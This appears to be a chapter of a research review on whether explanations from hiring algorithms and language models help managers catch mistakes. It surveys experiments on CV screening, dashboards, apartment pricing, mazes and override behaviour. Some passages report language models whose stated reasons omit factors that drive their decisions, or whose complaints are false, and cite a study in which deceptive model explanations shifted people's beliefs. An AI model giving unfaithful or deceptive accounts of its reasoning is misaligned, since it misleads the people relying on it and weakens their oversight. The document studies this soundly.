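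The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. The hidden factors they found in hiring each changed the interview rate by about 3 to 5 percentage points, mostly in favour of women and Black applicants. How often a factor stayed hidden depended on the model and on how the researchers signalled it. Every model except QwQ-32B cited Spanish-language ability too often for it to count as hidden. When the applicant's name signalled race, five of the seven models favoured Black applicants, usually without citing race.

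These effects are small compared with the difference between a strong and a weak CV. About a third of the hidden factors that Arcuschin and colleagues found across hiring, loans and university admissions have confidence intervals that include zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Still, a manager who reads the models' reasons one applicant at a time would have little chance of noticing a factor that changes 4 decisions in 100 and is seldom mentioned.

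The opposite test starts from a reason the model does give. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models quiz questions with several possible answers, each with a short profile. The models chose an answer and explained why they had ruled out another, typically because its profile lacked some fact, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact to that profile and asked again. For comparison, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

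In one group of three models, switching to the edited answer only when the missing fact was added was about 3.6 times as common as switching only when the irrelevant sentence was added, which suggests that the stated reason had some influence. The difference was not statistically significant in a second group of models, or in the original group when the questions had six possible answers instead of four. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. The quiz answers were mostly films and people, so the rate may differ for job applicants, but managers can easily catch this kind of error by checking the CV.

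### Identical CVs with different scores

An explanation based on the CV assumes that the CV determines the score. The worked rule gives applicant A 66 every time, but some commercial tools' scores vary from one run to the next. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) describes a test of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Two of the campaign group's staff wrote true CVs, one for a legal officer post and one for a technologist post. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) reports that the staff created ten identical listings for each post and applied once to each with the same CV.

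Talenteria gave the legal officer CV scores between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist CV scores between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications the same 28 per cent. In a second round, the staff set Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6. Two of the identical legal officer applications fell below that threshold, while others passed. Talenteria also applied the threshold inconsistently, rejecting two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

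The same CV received 5.5 once and 7.23 another time, and nothing in the CV can explain the difference. Both platforms still wrote summaries of how well each candidate matched the job, and the wording varied between identical applications. One Talenteria summary, shown next to a score of 7, described the legal officer candidate as having less than three years of relevant experience and lacking depth in human rights. A manager would probably find the same text just as convincing next to a score of 5.5.

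The summaries left out some influences on the scores. CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement scored higher than the staff's own CVs on both platforms, although one of the ChatGPT CVs had an unfilled placeholder instead of a degree. Privacy International suspects that keyword matching explains the higher scores. On Manatal, adding a requirement for one of six languages raised a legal officer candidate's match from 60 to 70 per cent, even though the CV listed no language qualifications. English was one of the six, so the platform may have inferred it from the CV, but it gave no reason for the change.

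Talenteria (2026) accepted in its reply that scores may vary to some extent and said that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It told Privacy International that it had since moved to a newer model and updated its scoring. The test shows that a fluent summary is not evidence of a stable score. However, it used only two people's CVs on free trials early in 2026, so it cannot show how much scores vary for paying customers now.

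### What 410 HR managers understood

Managers can also misread an explanation that contains no errors. Kalff and Simbeck, in *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), tested this with 410 HR managers in Germany. They recreated part of a dashboard from a recruiting tool on the market, which ranked three applicants and showed how well each one's skills matched the job. Every manager first saw this version without an explanation. The researchers then randomly assigned each manager to see one of three explained versions:

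- "Important features", a simple feature attribution, named what had influenced each applicant's rank, such as expected salary and work experience. It did not show how much each feature mattered or in which direction.
- "What if?" gave counterfactual explanations. For example, the applicant in third place would have come first with five more years of experience.
- "Ranking criteria" was a global explanation that listed more than five years of experience, an expected salary below €50,000 and additional qualifications. It gave no weights.

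To measure understanding, Kalff and Simbeck asked the managers to judge five factual statements about each dashboard by answering "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". The paper quotes two of them: "The person in second place has more suitable skills" and "The data foundation is known." Each correct answer earned a point, so someone guessing at random would average about 1.7 out of 5. The managers had also rated their own AI literacy on 15 statements, such as whether they could explain how machine learning works in general. The researchers used these ratings to group the managers into low (91 managers), medium (185) and high literacy (134).

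The table gives the average number of correct answers without and then with the explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

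Managers in all three literacy groups showed lower understanding when they saw the ranking criteria. Yet their average rating of the interface, which covered trustworthiness, transparency, comprehensibility and usefulness, rose from 2.85 to 3.11 with the criteria. Ratings also rose with the other two explanations. The increases were statistically significant among managers with medium or high literacy but not among those with low literacy. With the ranking criteria, medium-literacy managers rated the dashboard about half a point higher but got about half an answer fewer right, so an employer who asked them whether the explanation had helped would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

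The design makes it hard to say how much of the fall in understanding came from the explanations. Managers always saw the unexplained dashboard first, and no group saw it twice. They may have done worse the second time because they were tired of answering questions. They may also have rated the second dashboard higher because it was obviously meant to be the improved version.

Comparing the three groups removes any order effect they shared. At every level of literacy, the change in score from the first dashboard to the second was worse for managers who saw the ranking criteria than for those who saw the important features, by 0.34 points at low literacy, 0.68 at medium and 1.81 at high. The evidence that the criteria were harder to understand than the important features is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were worse than no explanation. Even the first conclusion is tentative,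 because Kalff and Simbeck report significance tests only for the change within each group.

The largest gain, from 1.98 to 3.35, started from an unusually low score. The other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same unexplained dashboard, and Kalff and Simbeck call the result astonishing. If the group had started at the average of those two scores, its gain would have been about 1 point instead of 1.4. A starting score that was low by chance can therefore account for some of the improvement, but it does not explain why this group finished with the highest score in the experiment.

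In all three experimental groups, managers who rated their AI literacy highly answered fewer questions correctly on the dashboard without explanations than those who rated it low. Kalff and Simbeck take this as a sign of overconfidence. If they are right, employers should not use self-assessed knowledge of AI to decide who is qualified to check a screening algorithm.

It is less clear why the ranking criteria were so unhelpful. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that the detail overwhelmed people, but there were only three short criteria. Managers may instead have inferred too much from them. For instance, the criteria do not show what data the algorithm learned from, but a manager who has read them may feel that "the data foundation is known". The missing weights may also have mattered, since *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found that people could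 predict a model's outputs better when it had few inputs and visible weights.

Kalff and Simbeck measured how well managers understood a mock-up dashboard but did not ask them to choose whom to hire. A manager who misreads the dashboard might still pick the best applicant, but one who cannot tell what it leaves out would probably have difficulty supplying the missing information.

### What users conclude about the job and about human judgement

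Explanations can also change what people believe about the task. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) compared people who made decisions without predictions, with unexplained predictions, or with predictions and feature attributions. In one study, members of the public played an investment game. In the other, property professionals estimated asking prices for real German apartments. The explanations changed how participants weighed the available information and how they thought the task worked, and these beliefs carried over to related decisions. Participants revised their beliefs selectively, in line with confirmation bias, so existing misconceptions could survive and even grow.

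A hiring manager who often reads that long experience raised an applicant's score may come to believe that experience makes people better at the job. That belief would be useful if the rule had found a real pattern and the explanation described it accurately. In the hypothetical case of the employment gaps, however, the rule never used experience. The manager would learn to value experience from a false explanation, and might apply that lesson to applicants whom no algorithm had scored.

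Unaided human judgement is not necessarily easier to understand. Privacy International argues that recruiters may disagree with one another but can at least explain their reasoning. But Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) found in *The Human Black-Box* that people believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, even when both are opaque, partly because they project their own way of deciding onto other humans more than onto algorithms. A manager may therefore accept a colleague's account of a rejection because it resembles how the manager would have decided. That account could be as incomplete as a language model's, and it is harder to test because the colleague cannot judge the same CV afresh with one detail changed.

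## Whether explanations help users catch the algorithm's mistakes

Even when an explanation describes the rule accurately and the manager understands it, the manager can catch a mistake only by noticing that something in the explanation conflicts with the applicant's file, and then deciding against the recommendation. For example, if the application form left out A's part-time jobs, the manager can see that the 8 points for experience conflict with the CV. But if B interviews well, has a long career and will still do the job badly, the 30, 24 and 18 points are all correct, so there is no conflict for the manager to find.

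### An overpriced apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021) ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants with a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, for nearly all apartments, the same predicted price. Only the model's presentation differed. The model used either two facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and it was either "clear", with each fact's weight on the screen, or a black box.

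In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Their guesses about the prediction were off by an average of $132,000 for the clear two-feature model, $206,000 and $239,000 for the two black boxes, and $261,000 for the clear eight-feature model. Visible weights therefore helped people anticipate the model's predictions only when there were few weights.

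Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although copying it would have made their estimates more accurate. The results for two unusual apartments at the end were more surprising. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced small apartments with several of them. One of the two, which the researchers invented, had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. People with a clear model could see the $350,000, which gave them what they needed to spot the problem, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those of people with a black box. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

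The harm disappeared in the third experiment, where 1,000 people priced all the apartments themselves before seeing any model. The researchers suspected two causes of the harm. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess of the model's output when they made their own estimate, and when the model's price was too high, an accurate guess was too high as well. The display of weights may also have overloaded people with information and drawn their attention away from the apartment. For the fourth experiment, the researchers dropped the guessing step and showed half of the 800 participants a warning that an apartment's layout was unusual. The table gives the average estimates for two invented apartments that the model overpriced, so lower figures are better.

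| | Clear model | Black box | Clear model, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

People with the clear model again corrected its mistakes less when there was no warning. Among people who saw the warning, the difference between the clear and black-box models was not statistically significant. Nobody had guessed the model's output this time, so overload is the more likely cause, but the researchers did not record what people looked at.

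The warning contained no information about how the model worked. It prompted people to look at the apartment again, and it helped users of both kinds of model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, and hiding the pricing model's weights until a user asks for them. An employer could try flagging applicants whose careers differ from those in the screening algorithm's training data. However, the participants were members of the public estimating apartment prices, and a recruiter who reads CVs every day may need less help to notice an unusual one.

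### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Several studies from before 2020 reported that people decided better when an algorithm explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, showed that those gains were weak evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes, because the algorithms were much more accurate than the people using them. In one study of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the algorithm alone 87 per cent, and people with explained advice 75 per cent. An explanation that persuaded people to copy the algorithm more often would have raised their accuracy even if they never caught one of its mistakes.

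Bansal and colleagues ran their own experiments with 1,626 participants, choosing cases on which the algorithm was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive (the algorithm was right 84 per cent of the time) or answered logic questions from American law-school admission tests (65 per cent). Some saw the algorithm's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential phrases in a review or gave a short written argument for an answer.

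On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. Showing them the algorithm's recommendation and its confidence raised this to 89 per cent, and adding a basic explanation left it at 88. No explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the recommendation and confidence.

On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the algorithm was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. These participants behaved like the deferential manager in the accuracy table. On book reviews, however, the explanation improved performance by about 5 per cent when the algorithm was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this is because participants could easily spot most of the algorithm's mistakes on books, and so learned to rely on it less.

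The researchers also tried to make people more sceptical of uncertain recommendations. One version of the display highlighted the evidence for both answers when the algorithm's confidence was low. People then agreed with the uncertain recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to work out the right answer, and the highlighted phrases may not have helped with that.

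Better explanations did not solve the problem either. When an expert chose the highlighted phrases for this display, participants in the beer task were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, although more of them rated the AI's assistance as useful (70 per cent, compared with 57 per cent).

### Reasons in fluent prose

Highlighted words are a crude way to give reasons, but a language model can write a paragraph that reads like a colleague's advice. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such paragraphs work better in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class, and it was right in roughly 67 to 76 per cent of cases. The 320 participants each judged 20 cases. They saw the prediction alone or with an explanation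 that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

The explanations did not significantly affect accuracy, but people followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The increase was only marginally significant for the persuasive explanation and seemed to weaken for the extreme one, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

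Explanations made people agree with the algorithm more often but did not raise their accuracy, even though the algorithm was usually right. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because people with explanations also followed wrong predictions more often. In some conditions, this increase was larger than the increase for correct predictions. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

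The experiment did not support the researchers' expectation that more persuasive explanations would make decisions worse. It did find some hints of harm. People took longer to decide after reading the extreme version, and fewer of those with either persuasive version beat the model's accuracy (about 23 per cent, against 30 per cent with the prediction alone), though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. GPT-4o, which wrote the explanations, was already outdated when data collection ended. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and expect similar results, but did not test the newer explanations on people.

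All of these explanations supported the model's actual prediction. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The two experiments give employers little reason to treat a persuasive written explanation as a safeguard against the model's mistakes.

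### Reading the reasons takes effort

Part of the problem may be that people do not read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to choose the incorrect option. 87 per cent of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed the instruction.

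The participants were not necessarily careless. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first answer, and people who decided within a few seconds were about as accurate as those who took longer. In general, participants spent about half as long on a suggestion that matched their first answer as on one that contradicted it. That is a sensible way to save time, but a manager who shares the algorithm's mistaken view of an applicant is unlikely to read the reasons closely enough to discover the mistake.

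People may also take the presence of reasons as a sign that the algorithm is competent. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several studies in which adding an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. It describes how this might happen with feature attributions. Users feel confirmed if the listed features match what they already believe, and if the features look odd, they can often think of a reason why the algorithm might still be right. The results with randomly highlighted hotel reviews that Guo and colleagues reanalysed fit this account.

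Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, estimating the fat in each listed ingredient is about as much work as estimating the fat in the whole meal. On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

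To test this, the researchers ran five experiments with 731 people and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no observable difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, where finding the exit alone took much more work, it reduced over-reliance, and an exploratory analysis found that accuracy rose.
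- Some participants received the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead. These were so tedious to follow that people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did with no explanation.
- When the highlighting changed colour after the path crossed a wall, nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version.
- Paying 50 cents rather than one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

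These results are a reason to revise the conclusion many researchers drew from earlier work, that explanations leave over-reliance unchanged or make it worse unless something forces people to think. They also count against the idea that simply having an explanation always increases trust, because the written directions did not increase over-reliance. But the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with visible proof that it was wrong, and users of a real screening tool can't count on having such proof.

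Incentives in hiring are also weaker. Paying managers for correct decisions, as in the maze experiment, would require outcome data for rejected applicants, which employers rarely have. Employers can more easily reduce the effort of checking, for example by linking each mark to the CV passage it came from.

### Whether the answer can be verified

Explanations help with the maze because a route is slow to find but quick to check. Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the recommended answer. They compare mazes to NP-complete problems, for which computers may need an enormous amount of time to find a solution but can check a proposed one quickly. Factual questions can work the same way. If an AI supports its answer with a sentence quoted from a trusted source, the reader can see from that sentence whether the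 answer is right. But highlighting the words that led an AI to call a review positive does not let the reader verify that the review is positive, because the words that matter most may be elsewhere in it.

To support the claim, they sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let users verify the AI's answer and whether the user and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five results where users could verify the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, people did just as well when shown only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

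Fok and Weld's division is almost too neat, because they decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known, and they acknowledge that this is usually a matter of degree. Their standard for success is also demanding, since the person and the AI together must outperform either alone. They count Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment as a failure, although participants gave more correct answers when the advice was explained than when it was not. Their claim is therefore better supported as an account of when people and algorithms together outperform either alone than as a rule that all other explanations are useless.

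Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the algorithm hardly matters. A highlighted route proves that a maze has an exit even if the AI found the exit in some other way, while an accurate list of weights may do nothing to show that a recommendation is right. This challenges Rudin's case for interpretable models, which rests on the explanation being the rule itself. The disagreement is partly about what explanations are for. A manager who wants to know whether the rule penalises parental leave needs a faithful explanation. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help with debugging an AI or predicting how well it will work on new cases.

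In hiring, a manager can verify some of what a tool reports but not the prediction itself. If the tool rejects a nurse for lacking a licence, the manager can look for the licence. If it gives applicant A a score of 40 for experience, the manager can count the years. But if it recommends applicant B, nothing in the file can prove that B will do well in the job. Explanations are therefore more likely to help managers catch wrong inputs and misapplied requirements than wrong predictions based on correct facts.

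### Deciding before seeing the advice

Employers can also change when managers see the AI's advice and explanations. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which are designs that push people to think for themselves, such as making them wait for the AI's explanation. According to Spillner and colleagues, the experiment compared three such designs with ordinary explained advice, and one of the three required people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less.

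Vasconcelos and colleagues also report that the forcing designs in that experiment made people less likely to follow correct advice, and that people performed best with the designs they least preferred and trusted. Rejecting correct advice limits the benefit of the forcing designs, because an algorithm that is usually right gives far more good advice than bad.

In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, people who first priced the apartments themselves corrected the model's large mistakes equally well whether or not the model was clear. This suggests that deciding first can at least prevent a clear model from doing harm. It is less clear whether deciding first, with or without an explanation, makes people good at telling right advice from wrong. In the dropout experiment, 283 people always answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. When it contradicted them, they switched to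 its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's 73 per cent.

The format of the explanation seemed to affect how easily people changed their minds. Bar charts and written explanations made people more likely to switch than no explanation did, while highlighting the data had no clear effect. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a written explanation switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73 per cent) as when it was right (77 per cent). For people with experience of AI, the figures were 37 and 51 per cent.

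These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers collected the data on charts and texts in a second round, after replacing the scripted AI of the first round with a real statistical model, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference. Across all formats, people with experience of AI were misled less often, but they also rejected good suggestions slightly more often. Spillner and colleagues could not tell whether these people understood the explanations better or were simply more sceptical.

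The longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up when the AI disagreed. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people become attached to a choice they have thought about in detail. If so, a manager who has carefully formed an opinion of an applicant may be less likely to change it when the AI disagrees, whether the AI is right or wrong.

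## Why people who can see the rule sometimes reject good advice

In most of the experiments described so far, explanations either made people agree with the algorithm more often or made little difference. But some managers find reasons to depart from a rule once they can see how it reaches its recommendations. Whether that harms their decisions depends on how their judgement compares with the rule, which personnel psychologists were studying long before employers bought screening software.

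### Formula against judgement

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies that compared two ways of making predictions from information about a person. Mechanical combination applies the same formula to everyone, as the worked rule does. In holistic combination, an expert or a panel weighs the test scores, interview notes and CV by judgement. The formulas predicted job performance more than 50 per cent better, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation.

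That figure compares validities, so it does not mean a formula halves the number of bad hires. A formula with a validity of 0.30 would be 50 per cent better than an expert with 0.20, but both would still make many mistakes.

The comparison gave the formulas no unfair advantage. No formula used information that the experts lacked. Kuncel and colleagues excluded formulas whose inputs researchers had chosen after seeing which ones predicted the outcome. They also adjusted the results because weights fitted to one group of people usually work less well on another.

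To explain the gap, they use the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced in the 1950s. The model separates several things that determine how well a person predicts:

- Rₑ is the validity of the best formula for the available information.
- G is how closely the person's usual weighting matches that formula.
- Rₛ is how consistently the person applies their own weighting from one applicant to the next.
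- C is any insight that the person has beyond a weighted sum.

If C is zero, then

validity of the person's judgement = Rₑ × G × Rₛ

Suppose the best formula has a validity of 0.50, and a manager scores 0.80 on both G and Rₛ. The manager's validity is then 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.32. If someone works out the manager's usual weights from past decisions and applies them mechanically, this removes the inconsistency but keeps the imperfect weights, and validity rises to 0.40. Studies have repeatedly found that a model of an expert outperforms the expert, which Kuncel and colleagues call one of the field's most striking findings. In the research they cite, C is usually zero or very small, which means that an expert's inconsistency usually reflects little or no real insight into particular people.

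Missing outcomes for rejected applicants and unreliable supervisor ratings probably make Kuncel and colleagues' estimates too low, because both weaken the correlations and the original studies did not contain enough data to correct for them. Later criticism concerns studies that did make such corrections. SIOP's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from a professional body for work psychologists, describes a 2022 paper in which Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had systematically overcorrected for the missing range of applicants. After the revision, structured interviews may predict performance better than cognitive tests. That may change what an employer should put into a formula, but it does not affect Kuncel and colleagues' comparison, which used uncorrected correlations.

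Expert judgement also has value. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies in which an assessor used judgement to combine the results of several methods, and it found that the assessors' recommendations were useful predictors. But a formula usually predicts performance better from the same information.

### Two reasons for the same override

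Kuncel and colleagues compared experts with formulas, whereas a manager using a screening algorithm sees the formula's result and can override it. Their findings still suggest which overrides are likely to help. For example, the worked rule rejected applicant A with a score of 66. One manager, impressed by A's work sample, thinks it should count for more. She mentally raises its weight to 0.7 and lowers the others to 0.2 and 0.1, which brings A to 72. If she used those weights for everyone, B would drop from 72 to 67 and miss the cut-off. But she changes them only for A, so she invites both.

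A second manager invites A because of A's experience with the team's new software, which the formula doesn't consider. This override may still be wrong, since the experience might matter little, and when the algorithm is usually right, an override has to exceed the break-even point worked out earlier. But the first manager only reweighted factors the formula already counted, and the lens research gives little reason to expect that to improve a prediction.

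A visible rule can help the second manager, but it also gives the first one weights to disagree with.

### Stock decisions at a fashion company

The best-known field evidence that a visible rule can lead people to override good advice comes from an experiment at a large fashion company, where employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article by Brown from MIT's business school, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

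For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received recommendations from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data and accounted for promotions and holidays. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

DeStefano and colleagues compared an interpretable model with one that allocators could not interpret, in situations where the two models performed similarly. Allocators accepted more recommendations from the model they could not interpret, and performed better with it. When they overruled the interpretable model in these situations, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue.

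DeStefano and colleagues then conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom were allocators who made the stock decisions. When the simple model made a surprising recommendation, the allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They made up stories that connected the sales figures with the recommendation, then overruled it because of those stories. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complex process.

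In an invented example, a shop sold 4 handbags three weeks ago, 4 the week after and 10 last week. The formula weights those weeks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so it recommends sending 7 bags. One allocator decides that a tour group caused last week's jump and sends 4. Another decides that the bag is catching on and sends 12. Both fully understand the formula. If either is wrong, the mistake is about why people bought handbags last week, which the formula contains no information about. A complex model that recommended 7 without showing its workings would give neither of them a number in the calculation to dispute.

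The interviews suggest that allocators also accepted the machine-learning model because they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this social proofing. The allocators could not question the model themselves, so they relied on the opinion of people who knew the work as well as they did.

The whole difference is harder to attribute to transparency because the two models also differed in their data, their method and who had helped to build them. Brown quotes the researchers' view that the combination of colleagues' involvement and an impenetrable model made people accept its advice. The experiment is good evidence that a company can lose money when staff overrule a simple visible rule, but it does not establish what would have happened if Tapestry had tested the same rule both visible and hidden.

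The result also comes from a setting in which the allocators felt very uncertain about the outcome. Fashion demand is hard to predict, so even a good recommendation often turns out badly. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues note in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* that the best available choice can still look wrong in hindsight, which may make people hesitant to use AI. Hiring probably resembles fashion in this respect, because promising applicants sometimes disappoint.

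In Balakrishnan and colleagues' experiment on product demand, described earlier, people predicted better once they knew the algorithm's inputs. This seems to contradict the Tapestry experiment, but those participants held private information of known value. The simple model at Tapestry ignored promotions and holidays, so an allocator who corrected only for those might have improved on it. The interviews suggest that allocators also questioned the recommendation itself.

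### Disclosing a hiring formula

A hiring experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of disclosure, because the algorithm stayed the same. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, recruited 744 people online as workers and 754 as managers. The workers solved visual puzzles, counted zeros in grids of numbers, and then did a "job" that mixed both tasks. Each manager studied the full results of 20 workers and then made 20 hiring decisions. For each decision, the manager saw two workers' genders and scores on the first two tasks, and tried to pick the one who had done better at the job. One randomly chosen decision earned the manager £2 if it was right.

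Finally, the managers chose whether to keep their own decisions or let an algorithm make them instead. The researchers told everyone that the algorithm used the same three facts and had learned from at least 200 workers. One group also saw the complete formula, along with an explanation in words:

predicted job score = 0.33 × puzzles + 0.39 × counting − 0.35 if male + 2.6

A woman who gets 4 puzzles and 6 counting tasks right has a predicted score of 6.26. A man with the same results gets 5.91, and one more correct puzzle would raise his score only to 6.24. This deduction for men reflects the data, in which women did slightly better at the job than men with the same earlier scores.

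Another group did not see the formula but learned how many of their own 20 decisions had been right and whether they had over- or underestimated that number. The table shows how many managers in each group delegated and how many made the choice that would earn them more.

| | Delegated to the algorithm | Made the better choice about delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| Formula disclosed | 32.2% | 36.3% |
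| Feedback on own decisions | 49.8% | 52.6% |

The algorithm picked the better worker 66.9 per cent of the time and the managers 55.9 per cent, so most managers lost money by relying on themselves. Disclosing the formula did not significantly change how many delegated to the algorithm. But with about 250 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 10 percentage points in delegation to a rise of 6. *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, as later published in *Management Science*, reports the same conclusion.

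Dargnies and colleagues attribute the managers' reluctance to overconfidence. On average, the managers thought they had made 11.5 correct decisions and had actually made 11.2, a small difference that was statistically significant only among men. Feedback had a larger effect on managers who had overrated themselves more. But the researchers' regression implies that it also raised delegation by about 13 points among managers who had estimated their score correctly, so overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation. Some managers may have known roughly how many decisions they had got right but not considered that 11 out of 20 is close to chance.

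The formula, by contrast, gave managers no information about their own performance and no figure for how often the algorithm was right. Even a manager who understood every term could not tell whether a formula using 0.33 and 0.39 would do better than their own judgement.

Dargnies and colleagues suggest that the formula's simplicity may also have put people off. Three inputs and a constant may look too crude to outperform a thoughtful person. The allocators at Tapestry might have reacted similarly to a three-week average. If so, disclosure could lower people's opinion of simple rules but not of complicated ones. But simplicity is a poor reason to reject a rule. Kuncel and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, which found that using a formula instead of judgement matters much more than how sophisticated the formula is.

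The deduction for men may have bothered some managers too, and a real employer would have legal reasons to avoid it. Among the people playing workers, 47 per cent preferred the algorithm to a human manager when it used gender. Dropping gender from the formula raised that share to 59 per cent, while disclosing the formula with gender still in it raised the share only to 51 per cent, which was not a significant change.

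The experiment is a limited model of hiring. Members of the public played the managers, and they could see each worker's exact scores on the tasks that made up the job. They also had to accept or refuse the algorithm as a whole before seeing any of its recommendations. Managers at work usually receive a recommendation for each applicant and can accept some and reject others, so the result is better evidence of willingness to use an algorithm than of how people override individual recommendations.

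There is some evidence that explanations can make people more willing to use an algorithm. Dargnies and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Yeomans and colleagues, in which detailed descriptions of a recommender system improved people's understanding of it and their opinion of its quality. But they also cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants mostly used an algorithm's forecasts when they knew nothing about its performance, but became reluctant to use them after learning that it made mistakes. An algorithm that picks the better of two workers 67 per cent of the time is wrong about a third of the time, so managers who use it will soon see it make mistakes.

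### When departures from the advice pay off

An employer who wants fewer overrides should first find out whether they do any harm. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, review earlier research on the effects of overrides and find no consistent pattern. Sometimes people override a recommendation because they have additional information. In one study overrides helped only if they were small, and in another only if they were large. Several other studies, including Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, link overrides to worse outcomes.

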